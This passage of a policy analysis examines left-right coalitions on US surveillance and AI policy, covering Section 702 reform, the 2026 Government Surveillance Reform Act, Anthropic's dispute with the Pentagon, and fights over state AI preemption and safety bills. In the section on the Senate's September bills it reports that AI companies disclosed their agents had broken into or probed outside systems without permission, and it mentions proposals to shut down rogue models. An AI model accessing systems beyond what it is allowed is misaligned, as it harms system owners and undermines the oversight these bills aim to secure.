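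Opponents of the Common Core, a set of national school standards, had less contact with each other. Conservative media figures attacked the standards first, and left-wing activists joined in later. Seven state legislatures suspended or overturned the standards, but the opponents never agreed on a replacement. In 2016, 42 states were still using them, and some of the others had adopted nearly identical ones under a new name.

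The climate campaign failed outright because an endorsement from an unlikely ally does little good when the ally's own members don't support it. Between 2005 and 2009, environmental foundations quietly supported a group of evangelicals who wanted to protect the environment. When a bill to cap carbon emissions gained momentum in Congress, the funders pressed the group for public statements that might sway conservative senators. Leading conservatives asked evangelical leaders to silence the group. The leaders could do so without a backlash because the campaign had not had time to build support in the churches.

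From these cases Hurlburt and Polimedio identified several conditions that help such coalitions:

- The issue is not essential to holding either party together.
- A change within or between the parties has created an opening.
- The proposal appeals to both liberals and libertarians, for example by protecting personal liberty or saving money.
- The campaign has support outside Washington, and enough time and money for its members to learn to trust each other.

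The list of conditions is plausible, but four cases are too few to test it, and the conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain. There is also no comparison with similar campaigns by one side alone.

In May 2016, New America expected another divided government and called cross-ideological cooperation "the future of American policymaking." The November election gave Republicans the White House and both chambers of Congress. The following April, Hurlburt (2017) recalled that organizers and think-tank staff had predicted that weakened party leaders would give way to these coalitions on more and more issues, perhaps leading to a political realignment or "a new golden age of dealmaking." That prediction did not hold for surveillance policy. In January 2018, Congress renewed Section 702 for six years with the support of both parties' leaders. But the criminal justice campaign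 won its largest federal victory that December.

### What made criminal justice different?

New America's criminal justice study, by the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, traces the campaign to Texas. Republicans had won complete control of the state government, so they no longer needed to attack Democrats as soft on crime. Conservatives who were confident of their standing in the party began to question long sentences, and progressive groups worked with them. Foundations paid for years of this work before it drew attention in Washington. Falling crime also made the subject less risky for politicians.

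The campaign then spread to other states. The Pew Charitable Trusts credits it with sentencing reforms in 31 of them, although Pew was one of its main funders.

A broad sentencing bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 15 to 5 in 2015. It had President Barack Obama's support and backers on the left and right, but Mitch McConnell never brought it to the floor. Three years later, Congress passed the narrower First Step Act, 87 to 12 in the Senate and 358 to 36 in the House. The act shortened some mandatory drug sentences and let many federal prisoners earn earlier release by completing programs.

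Much the same alliance supported both bills, so its breadth cannot explain why only the second passed. The biggest change was probably that a Republican president, Donald Trump, backed the second bill, which made it politically safer for hesitant Republican senators to support it. The Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police union, also endorsed it. Tom Cotton, who has also defended the government's surveillance powers, led the unsuccessful opposition.

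The First Step Act is the best federal evidence that such a coalition can win a new law without an expiring power to bargain over. But the surveillance coalition faces harder conditions:

| | Criminal justice | Warrant rule for Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Can states go first? | Yes, they run most prisons | No, the program is federal |
| Evidence that reform is safe | Public figures on crime and prisons | Mostly classified |
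| Law enforcement | Largest police union backed the 2018 act | FBI opposes the rule |
| President at the key vote | Trump in favor, 2018 | Biden against, 2024 |
| Public mood | Crime had fallen for years | Fear can return after a single attack |

The first two differences probably matter most. A conservative in Georgia could look at Texas and see that shorter sentences had not brought a crime wave. No state can test a warrant rule for foreign-intelligence data, so senators have to rely on predictions from the agencies that oppose the rule. Face recognition, license-plate cameras and state purchases of data are more like criminal justice, because a state can restrict its own police and publish the results.

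### Did the coalition help, or did it pick a winner?

Most of this research compares bills, rules or legislators that differ in many ways besides their supporters. A bill that helps veterans file claims will attract groups of every kind because hardly anyone loses from it, and it will probably pass for the same reason. Its diverse support would then not be the reason it passed.

The researchers tried to reduce this problem. Lorenz accounted for how many groups lobbied on each bill and how closely they were divided, among other things. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues compared each legislator's record across years, so their result does not simply reflect a difference between popular and unpopular members. But a member can introduce less controversial bills in one Congress than in the next, and those bills would attract more cosponsors from the other party and get further.

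Organizations also choose where to spend their effort. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they take its bipartisanship as a sign that it will win. Some of the best-supported coalitions may therefore form around bills that already had good prospects. This concern applies less to the surveillance coalition than to most, since it has spent more than a decade pushing for a warrant rule that keeps losing.

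None of these studies looks at surveillance separately, and bills to limit it are unusual because their main opponents are government agencies that can brief legislators in secret. Researchers could use LaPira's method for a more direct test, showing congressional staff the same warrant bill endorsed by the ACLU alone, by the ACLU and a technology company, or by the ACLU and a gun-rights group. Half the staff could also read a warning from the FBI. If the gun-rights group's endorsement made Republican staff more willing to recommend the bill even after reading the warning, that would be good evidence that the coalition's unusual membership wins votes.

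## Has the coalition taken up government use of AI?

The coalition has taken up AI mainly as a new reason for its old demands. Its main bill in Congress would make it harder for federal agencies to obtain the personal data that AI systems analyze, but no section covers the analysis itself. Two AI policy groups have joined the campaign for the bill. In a separate dispute, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon canceled the company's contracts.

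### What the Government Surveillance Reform Act would require

Two Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Zoe Lofgren, and two Republicans, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Warren Davidson, introduced the bill on March 12, 2026. It would renew Section 702 for four years and add many reforms. The summary from Lofgren's office includes updated "privacy protections for AI and other modern technologies." This mostly means that agents would need a warrant to get people's conversations with chatbots, not that the government's own use of AI would be limited.

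The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would bar federal law-enforcement agencies from paying for the personal data of Americans anywhere or of anyone else in the United States. The ban would also cover anything derived from that data, and it would count subscriptions and access fees as payment. Intelligence agencies could not acquire such data even for free.

Under the text, an agency could not buy the data even with a warrant, although the sponsors describe this as a ban on buying data without one. The agency would have to use the warrant to compel the broker to hand over the data, under the same standard that applies to an online service. The text makes exceptions for background checks, job applicants, rewards to whistleblowers and information that people have chosen to make public. The exception for public information does not cover location or biometric data,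 so an agency probably could not use it to buy face templates made from social-media photos.

Agents would also need a warrant to make companies disclose location information, web-browsing records and search records. The bill defines search records to include what a person types or says to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. A warrant for someone's future browsing could last up to 30 days unless a judge extended it.

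For Section 702, the sponsors chose the milder warrant rule, which generally requires a warrant or a surveillance-court order only to read the results of a search.

The emergency exceptions differ from rule to rule. An agent with no time to get a warrant could read Section 702 results without one if someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The government would then have to explain the decision to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days. Intelligence agencies could acquire data in the same circumstances. In some emergencies, agents could start tracking a phone at once and apply for a warrant within 48 hours.

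The ban on purchases by law enforcement has no emergency exception. If someone kidnapped a child, the FBI could not buy the kidnapper's location from a broker, but it could ask the phone company, because existing law lets phone companies volunteer records when a life is in danger.

### One purchase under current law and under the bill

Suppose a federal law-enforcement agency buys a month of location data from a broker, covering 40,000 phones that passed through a city center. If each phone transmits its position 100 times a day, the file contains 120 million points. The file contains no names, but a language model with access to other records can work out where each phone is overnight, match that address with property records, and describe the phone owner's job, church, doctor and friends.

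Agencies maintain that they may buy such a file without a warrant, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Few federal rules limit what an agency does with the file once it has it. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government files on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts authorized law-enforcement activity.

| Step | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
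| Buy the file | Allowed, according to the agencies | Forbidden |
| Compel the broker to hand it over | Probably needs a warrant since *Chatrie* | Needs a warrant |
| Have a model profile everyone in it | Few limits | No separate rule on the analysis |
| Look up one person in the results | No court order needed | Court order needed, unless the person consents or the search is to protect that person |
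| Get the profiles from another agency | Generally allowed | Forbidden if buying the data directly would have broken the ban |
| Use the profiles in court | Allowed unless a judge finds a constitutional violation | Forbidden |

The bill covers derived data, so the agency could not avoid the ban by having the broker run the model and sell only the finished profiles. It also covers anonymous data that someone could reasonably link to a person, so calling the file anonymous would not be enough to exempt it.

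A larger risk is an exception for mixed data. Agencies could still buy a dataset about foreigners that included some Americans' records if they had no reasonable way to exclude them. They would have to remove those records before using the data, and law-enforcement agencies would have to destroy any that a search turned up, without reading them. How well this worked would depend on what counted as reasonable. AI might help, because a model that can infer where a phone's owner lives can also identify the Americans whose records an agency must delete.

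### What the bill leaves open

The purchase ban for law enforcement applies only when the agency gives something of value for the data, so it might not cover customer records that a store chain gave the FBI for free. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation analysis that supports the bill, acknowledges this gap for data other than location. It suggests that Congress at least require companies to get people's clear and informed consent before volunteering their data. The bill does not go that far, but it tells the attorney general to write rules limiting what agencies keep and share when phone and internet companies volunteer records in emergencies or to protect their own services.

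The sponsors' summary also overstates the scope of the purchase ban. It describes a ban on purchases by the federal government, but the bill's text names law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. A military office or benefits agency that is neither may be free to keep buying data. State and local police could also keep buying it, but they would have to publish yearly reports on their spending and the kinds of data they got. The bill would stop federal agencies from obtaining data that local police had acquired in a way federal law forbids for federal agents.

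The bill's definition of location information covers only positions calculated from radio signals, such as those a phone sends. A camera that recognizes a face or license plate also reveals where someone was, but without a radio signal, so the bill's warrant rule for location would not cover the camera's records. The purchase ban might still cover them if a company sold them.

The purchase ban would also do little about records that agencies collected themselves, such as tax returns and immigration files. An AI model can combine those records into detailed profiles without the agency buying anything.

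Two provisions come close to regulating AI analysis. One defines a Section 702 query to include automated searches and requires agencies to attribute each automated search to the officer who caused it. An agent who told a model to find the Ohio furniture importer's emails would be responsible for that search, as if the agent had typed her address. But a query means using "1 or more terms" to retrieve information. If the agent instead told the model to read a whole collection and flag anyone who seemed suspicious, a government lawyer might argue that this was not a query.

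The other provision would require the surveillance court to appoint an outside technical expert whenever the government asked it to approve a new technology or a new use of an existing one, unless the court explained in writing why the request involved neither. An expert could ask how often a model wrongly flags people. But this would help only when the government needed the court's approval, which agencies don't need to use AI on purchased or public data.

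The sponsors' focus on access to data is understandable. A warrant requirement is familiar, and it works the same way whether a person or a model reads the records. A rule on analysis would force the partners to decide which uses of AI they could accept, and conservatives who want more immigration enforcement might give very different answers from progressives who want less. Focusing on access avoids that argument, but it means the bill does least about data the government already holds.

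### The rules that agencies have now

The White House has written most of the federal rules on agencies' use of AI. In March 2024, President Joe Biden's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using those that did not meet its minimum standards. The Trump administration replaced these instructions in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. It gave agencies a year to test their "high-impact" systems, assess the systems' likely effects and arrange for human oversight. A senior AI official in each agency could waive the requirements.

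Administrations of both parties have accepted that agencies should check an AI system before it affects people's rights. But they did so through instructions from the president's staff, which a later president can withdraw without Congress's approval. The instructions also do not apply to national security systems, which are used for some of the most sensitive surveillance.

Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, tried to put similar safeguards into law in 2024. Their bill would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI systems before buying and using them. A Senate committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill took the usual bipartisan route through a committee, without a campaign from both the left and the right.

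### AI policy groups join the campaign

None of the 14 organizations that endorsed the surveillance bill in March 2026 works mainly on AI. In April, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy think tank, recommended the bill because it was worried about the concentration of power. It argued that a government that can cheaply analyze everyone's data gains a kind of control over its citizens that will be hard to take back. It saw the bill as a way to limit that control without slowing AI development or weakening the United States against its rivals.

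This argument could reach people the older coalition has trouble persuading. A senator who opposes most AI regulation because of competition with China can support a bill that doesn't restrict AI companies' research. Support from a new kind of interest should also help a bill more than another civil-liberties group's endorsement, by Lorenz's estimate of how committees choose bills.

The foundation concedes that a warrant requirement would make some investigations "marginally slower," but replies that the Fourth Amendment already slows house searches, wiretaps and requests for bank records in the same way. Bank records are a poor example, because the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect customers' records held by their bank. "Marginally" also understates the delay when agents buy location data because they have no suspect. The bill could stop that line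 of investigation, at least for a while.

In August a second group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports more regulation of AI, took the same side. Its *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) calls the surveillance bill the best way to renew Section 702 because it would protect Americans' communications from warrantless AI analysis. The group's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.

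Some members of Congress object that the reforms would slow critical national-security investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that an agency with good reason to suspect an American can likely show probable cause, and that the bill has exceptions for emergencies. The group also cites a 2023 finding by the federal privacy oversight board that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the program overall. The board has since lost the ability to issue such reports, so nobody outside the agencies is likely to update that finding soon.

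These are good answers when the FBI already suspects someone, but they do not fully address the agencies' claim that they often search to find out whether there is anything to suspect. AI makes that disagreement more important. If a model can check every American in a collection with almost no effort, early searches become more useful to the agencies and more intrusive for everyone else.

The group also thought the lapse of Section 702 had given Congress time to write reforms without a deadline pushing it toward an unchanged renewal. But the Email Privacy Act had no deadline either, and the Senate never passed it, so the extra time may not help. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the surveillance bill by early December.

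### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

While the coalition was asking Congress for limits on surveillance, Anthropic was trying to set them by contract. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the company's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

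Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

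President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

Todd Blanche, writing as attorney general, made the government's main argument, that military authority belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

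The two sides' contract terms on surveillance differed most where the law restricts the government least. The government considers it lawful to buy location data without a warrant, so under an "any lawful use" contract, a Pentagon agency could argue that it was allowed to buy the file of 40,000 phones and have Claude profile their owners. Anthropic's term would probably have forbidden this, although "mass surveillance" is vague enough that the two sides could have disagreed about a smaller file.

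### Two designations, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to fight in two courts.

| Date, 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Early ruling for Anthropic |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Struck down the other designation and blocked the wider bans |
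| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the 2018-law designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company could access Claude after the military had installed it, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press.

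The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to military needs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, in April the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had reason to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

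The rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its own systems but blocked the wider bans. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

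### Who took Anthropic's side?

Some coalition members became involved early. In March, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic's request for early relief. They wanted to tell the judges how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and what AI could do with it. The Foundation for American Innovation also filed a brief, according to an April order of the D.C. Circuit (2026).

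The right was divided. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, backed the Pentagon and said it had filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company was free to decline the government's business but could not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

After the September ruling, support for Anthropic broadened and moved further from the issue of surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop, a defense-technology news site, that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned the decision would "threaten all defense contractors." According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, Catholic theologians and Leon Panetta, who led the CIA under Obama, also urged the court to rehear the case. A contractor that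 fears losing its business over a disagreement could support Anthropic without having a view on data brokers. This makes the case easier to support, but its supporters may not help the coalition pass a surveillance bill.

Thayer has a point about accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic and it could drop its ban on mass surveillance as easily as it adopted it. But calling the ban a veto overstates the company's power, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish moving classified work about seven months after the removal order. Replacing Claude was slow enough to inconvenience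 the military, but Anthropic's refusal did not deprive it of AI.

Thayer's argument that elected officials should set the limits is also a reason for Congress to write them into law. The surveillance bill would narrow what "any lawful use" means for every supplier at once, at least when the customer is an intelligence or law-enforcement agency.

### AI companies are not in the position of Google in 2014

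The large technology companies that backed the USA FREEDOM Act after the Snowden leaks were useful allies because their commercial interests matched the coalition's demands. The act was expected to help all of them, so supporting it gave no competitor an advantage.

AI companies have some of the same reasons to help. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and they may say less if government agents can read those conversations without a warrant. The surveillance bill would give AI companies a clear rule to cite when the government asks for these conversations. But none of the 14 organizations that endorsed the bill in March was an AI or technology company.

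AI companies also sell the government tools for analyzing everyone else's data. If one company refuses to allow a use, a competitor can win the contract by allowing it, so a company that sets limits alone may lose money without preventing any surveillance. A law that applied to all suppliers would remove that disadvantage, which gives a company like Anthropic a commercial reason to support the coalition's bill. A competitor that has just won the Pentagon's business has less reason to support it.

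## Does the alliance survive when the target is AI companies?

The alliance mostly splits when the target is AI companies. Its progressive and consumer groups want rules for those companies, while its free-market groups generally oppose new rules and have supported stopping the states from writing their own. The best test so far has been the fight over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to leave states free to regulate AI, but the senators who voted together have not agreed on what the rules should be.

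### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. But Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort there, made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state that kept regulating AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

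The two sides disagreed about how much the condition covered. Cruz's office told Axios (2025) that it applied to laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems," but not to general consumer-protection law. Critics feared that the wording put a $42 billion broadband program at risk. If the 50 states shared the money equally, each would get $10 million from the new fund, an amount many could afford to give up, but about $840 million from the broadband program.

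Supporters of the moratorium argued that a company selling software nationwide should not have to follow 50 different laws, and that the strictest large state would end up setting the rules for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but the moratorium would have suspended state rules for a decade without creating one.

Demand Progress, one of the main progressive groups in the surveillance coalition, drafted a letter opposing the proposed AI moratorium, and more than 100 organizations signed it. On the right, Josh Hawley vowed to do "everything I can to kill" the moratorium, according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*. Rand Paul joined the opposition in June, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). State officials of both parties also objected. Megan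 Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity" (quoted by PBS).

### What did 99 senators agree on?

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz negotiated a five-year version that would have exempted child-safety laws and laws like Tennessee's if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. But a law against copying voices with AI almost inevitably burdens AI, and critics quoted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website concluded that the deal would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

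Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday and joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey on an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis voted no, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, according to The Washington Times (2025).

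The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) credited the moratorium's defeat to "a massive coalition of people from across the aisle and country." Pressure from both sides probably cost Cruz his majority, but fewer senators had opposed him than the final count suggests. Once Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium was likely to lose, and senators who liked it had little to gain by defending it. Republican leaders also needed to finish the budget bill, which passed 51 to 50 later that day, according to Inside Privacy.

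The amendment also only deleted text, so its supporters had to agree only on what to stop, like the Republicans and progressives who blocked long renewals of Section 702. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a national framework for AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Paul, who generally opposes federal regulation, could also vote for it because he did not want the federal government to overrule the states.

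Tillis was willing to restrict the government's own AI but not to let states regulate everyone else's. He had cosponsored the 2024 bill that would have made federal agencies assess the risks of AI systems before using them, yet he was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium.

### From an executive order to a draft law

House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defense bill at the end of 2025 but left it out. On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked for a draft federal law to override state rules.

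The order said this draft should not override states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI. That exception mattered to the surveillance coalition because a law that followed the order would not override Maine's limits on police face recognition. The 2025 moratorium might have covered those limits, since they regulate an AI system.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has acted, or when an agency uses power that Congress gave it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal attempt since the order to override state laws. The order can still lead a state to weaken a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its federal money.

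In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal oversight in exchange for limits on state law. It would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, and would bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a freeze that appears to exclude state laws on how people use AI, which would presumably include laws on police use.

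The draft, a conventional bipartisan compromise, drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House Democrats opposed it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. An AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

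States would also lose more from a freeze now than they would have in 2025. In September 2026, California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican-governed Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Congress does not appear to have passed any preemption law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

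### The Senate's September bills

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including US government websites in OpenAI's case. Senators responded by trying to pass safety bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that skips the roll-call vote. A single objection blocks a bill, so these attempts show who opposed the bills but not how many senators supported them.

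| Date | Bill | Main rule | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16 | John Kennedy (R), AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models must have a shutdown switch | Rand Paul (R) |
| September 29 | Mark Warner (D), AI Safety Board | Federal standards, and access to new models 45 days before release | Ted Cruz (R) |
| September 30 | Marsha Blackburn (R), deepfake lawsuits | People may sue over AI-generated deepfakes | Ted Cruz (R) |

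Kennedy's bill would have let the companies decide whether to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul was therefore not blocking a new government power to turn off AI. He objected that the requirement might apply to search engines and medical software, and instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. The next day, Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor (quoted in WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)). His objection to the procedure is reasonable, but Congress had already held years of meetings on AI without passing safety rules for developers.

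Warner's bill would have given the government a larger role by creating a board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for AI developers. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws," so the 2025 dispute over preemption was still delaying safety legislation.

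Cruz's objection to Blackburn's bill, reported in Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), continued their dispute from the previous year.

Cruz was negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on another bill. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

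The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on September 29. It promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves.

### Who supports which limits?

The surveillance coalition's free-market members have fairly consistently favored limits on government power. The R Street Institute supported the USA FREEDOM Act, the Cato Institute supported the challenge to Norfolk's license-plate cameras, and Americans for Prosperity endorsed the 2026 surveillance bill. All three also generally prefer fewer rules for AI companies. Adam Thierer of R Street proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation in 2024, a year before House Republicans took up the idea. Americans for Prosperity backed the 2025 moratorium,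 and Cato scholars have favored a light national approach over separate state rules.

Progressive groups, including EPIC and the ACLU, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), EPIC called the provision "dangerous" and thanked senators of both parties for removing it. Populist conservatives like Hawley distrust large technology companies at least as much as they distrust federal agencies. In September 2026, Hawley called for mandatory national-security testing of AI models before release and said he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for harm.

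| Supports | Who | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on government and rules for companies | ACLU, EPIC, Demand Progress | Back surveillance reform; opposed the moratorium |
| Limits on government and rules for companies | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Backs the 2026 surveillance bill and more AI regulation |
| Some limits on government, and rules for companies | Hawley | Ten-day limit on license-plate data; mandatory model testing |
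| Mainly limits on government | Americans for Prosperity, Cato, R Street | Back surveillance reform; favor few rules for AI developers |
| Mainly limits on government | Paul | Blocked the shutdown-switch bill, but also opposed the moratorium |
| Mainly rules for companies | Warner | AI Safety Board; Section 702 renewal without a warrant rule |
| Neither | Trump administration | Voluntary AI accord; sought an unchanged Section 702 renewal |

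The categories are approximate, because a group can oppose preemption without supporting any particular federal rule, and a free-market group may accept a narrow one. Still, Warner wanted stronger rules for AI companies than Paul did, although Paul has spent years trying to restrict surveillance and Warner has helped to preserve it.

### Restraining an agency or creating one

The alliance splits mainly because a warrant rule takes power away from the government, while most rules for AI companies give it more. A rule that the FBI needs a warrant to read someone's chatbot conversations, for example, would not require companies to get licenses or Congress to create a new regulator.

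If Congress instead required AI companies to submit models for testing, some agency would have to hire testers, decide what counts as dangerous and punish companies that refused. Progressives often consider this an ordinary use of government, like regulating drugs or aircraft. Libertarians see it as giving more power to the institution the surveillance coalition was formed to restrain. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that worry more concrete, because an administration that can approve or delay a model can use that power to punish a developer that refuses to help with surveillance.

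How much power the government gains depends on the rule. Licensing gives an agency the most, because the agency can stop a product before it harms anyone. Private auditing needs less government involvement, although someone still has to decide who qualifies as an auditor. Liability leaves most decisions to courts after harm has happened, so libertarians might accept it more easily. But Cruz blocked even Blackburn's bill on deepfake lawsuits, which suggests that avoiding a new agency is not enough to win over every opponent.

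Proposals for shutdown switches show the same differences. Kennedy's bill gave the switch to companies. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed giving the federal government clear authority to shut down rogue models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Frazier warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off or when using it would be justified.

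Preemption is harder for libertarians because two of their principles conflict. A moratorium on state AI laws would reduce regulation but let Washington overrule the states. In 2025, R Street and Americans for Prosperity gave more weight to reducing regulation, and Paul apparently gave more weight to protecting state authority.

### Can company data be separated from government surveillance?

The best argument against treating government and companies separately is that agencies get so much of their information from companies. If a weather app never stored a phone's location, neither a broker nor the FBI could buy it. When Google moved location histories onto users' devices, it ended geofence searches that courts had been willing to approve.

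On this view, New Jersey's ban on selling sensitive data is a surveillance reform as well as a consumer law. If a coalition restricts only the government's purchases, companies still hold the data, and an agency might get it through a court order, voluntary disclosure or a future change in the law.

This argument is strong for rules about collecting and selling personal data but much weaker for rules about the safety of AI models. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not reduce the data the government can obtain, and some safety rules could even increase it. Warner's bill would have required companies to report safety incidents, and a report about a dangerous user might include that person's conversations unless the board protected users' privacy. The draft Great American AI Act would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies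 from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government. The ACLU and EFF opposed that law in 2015 as a threat to privacy.

The partners might not agree even on data. A free-market group may object to stopping an app from selling location records to advertisers, even though police could later get the records from one of those advertisers.
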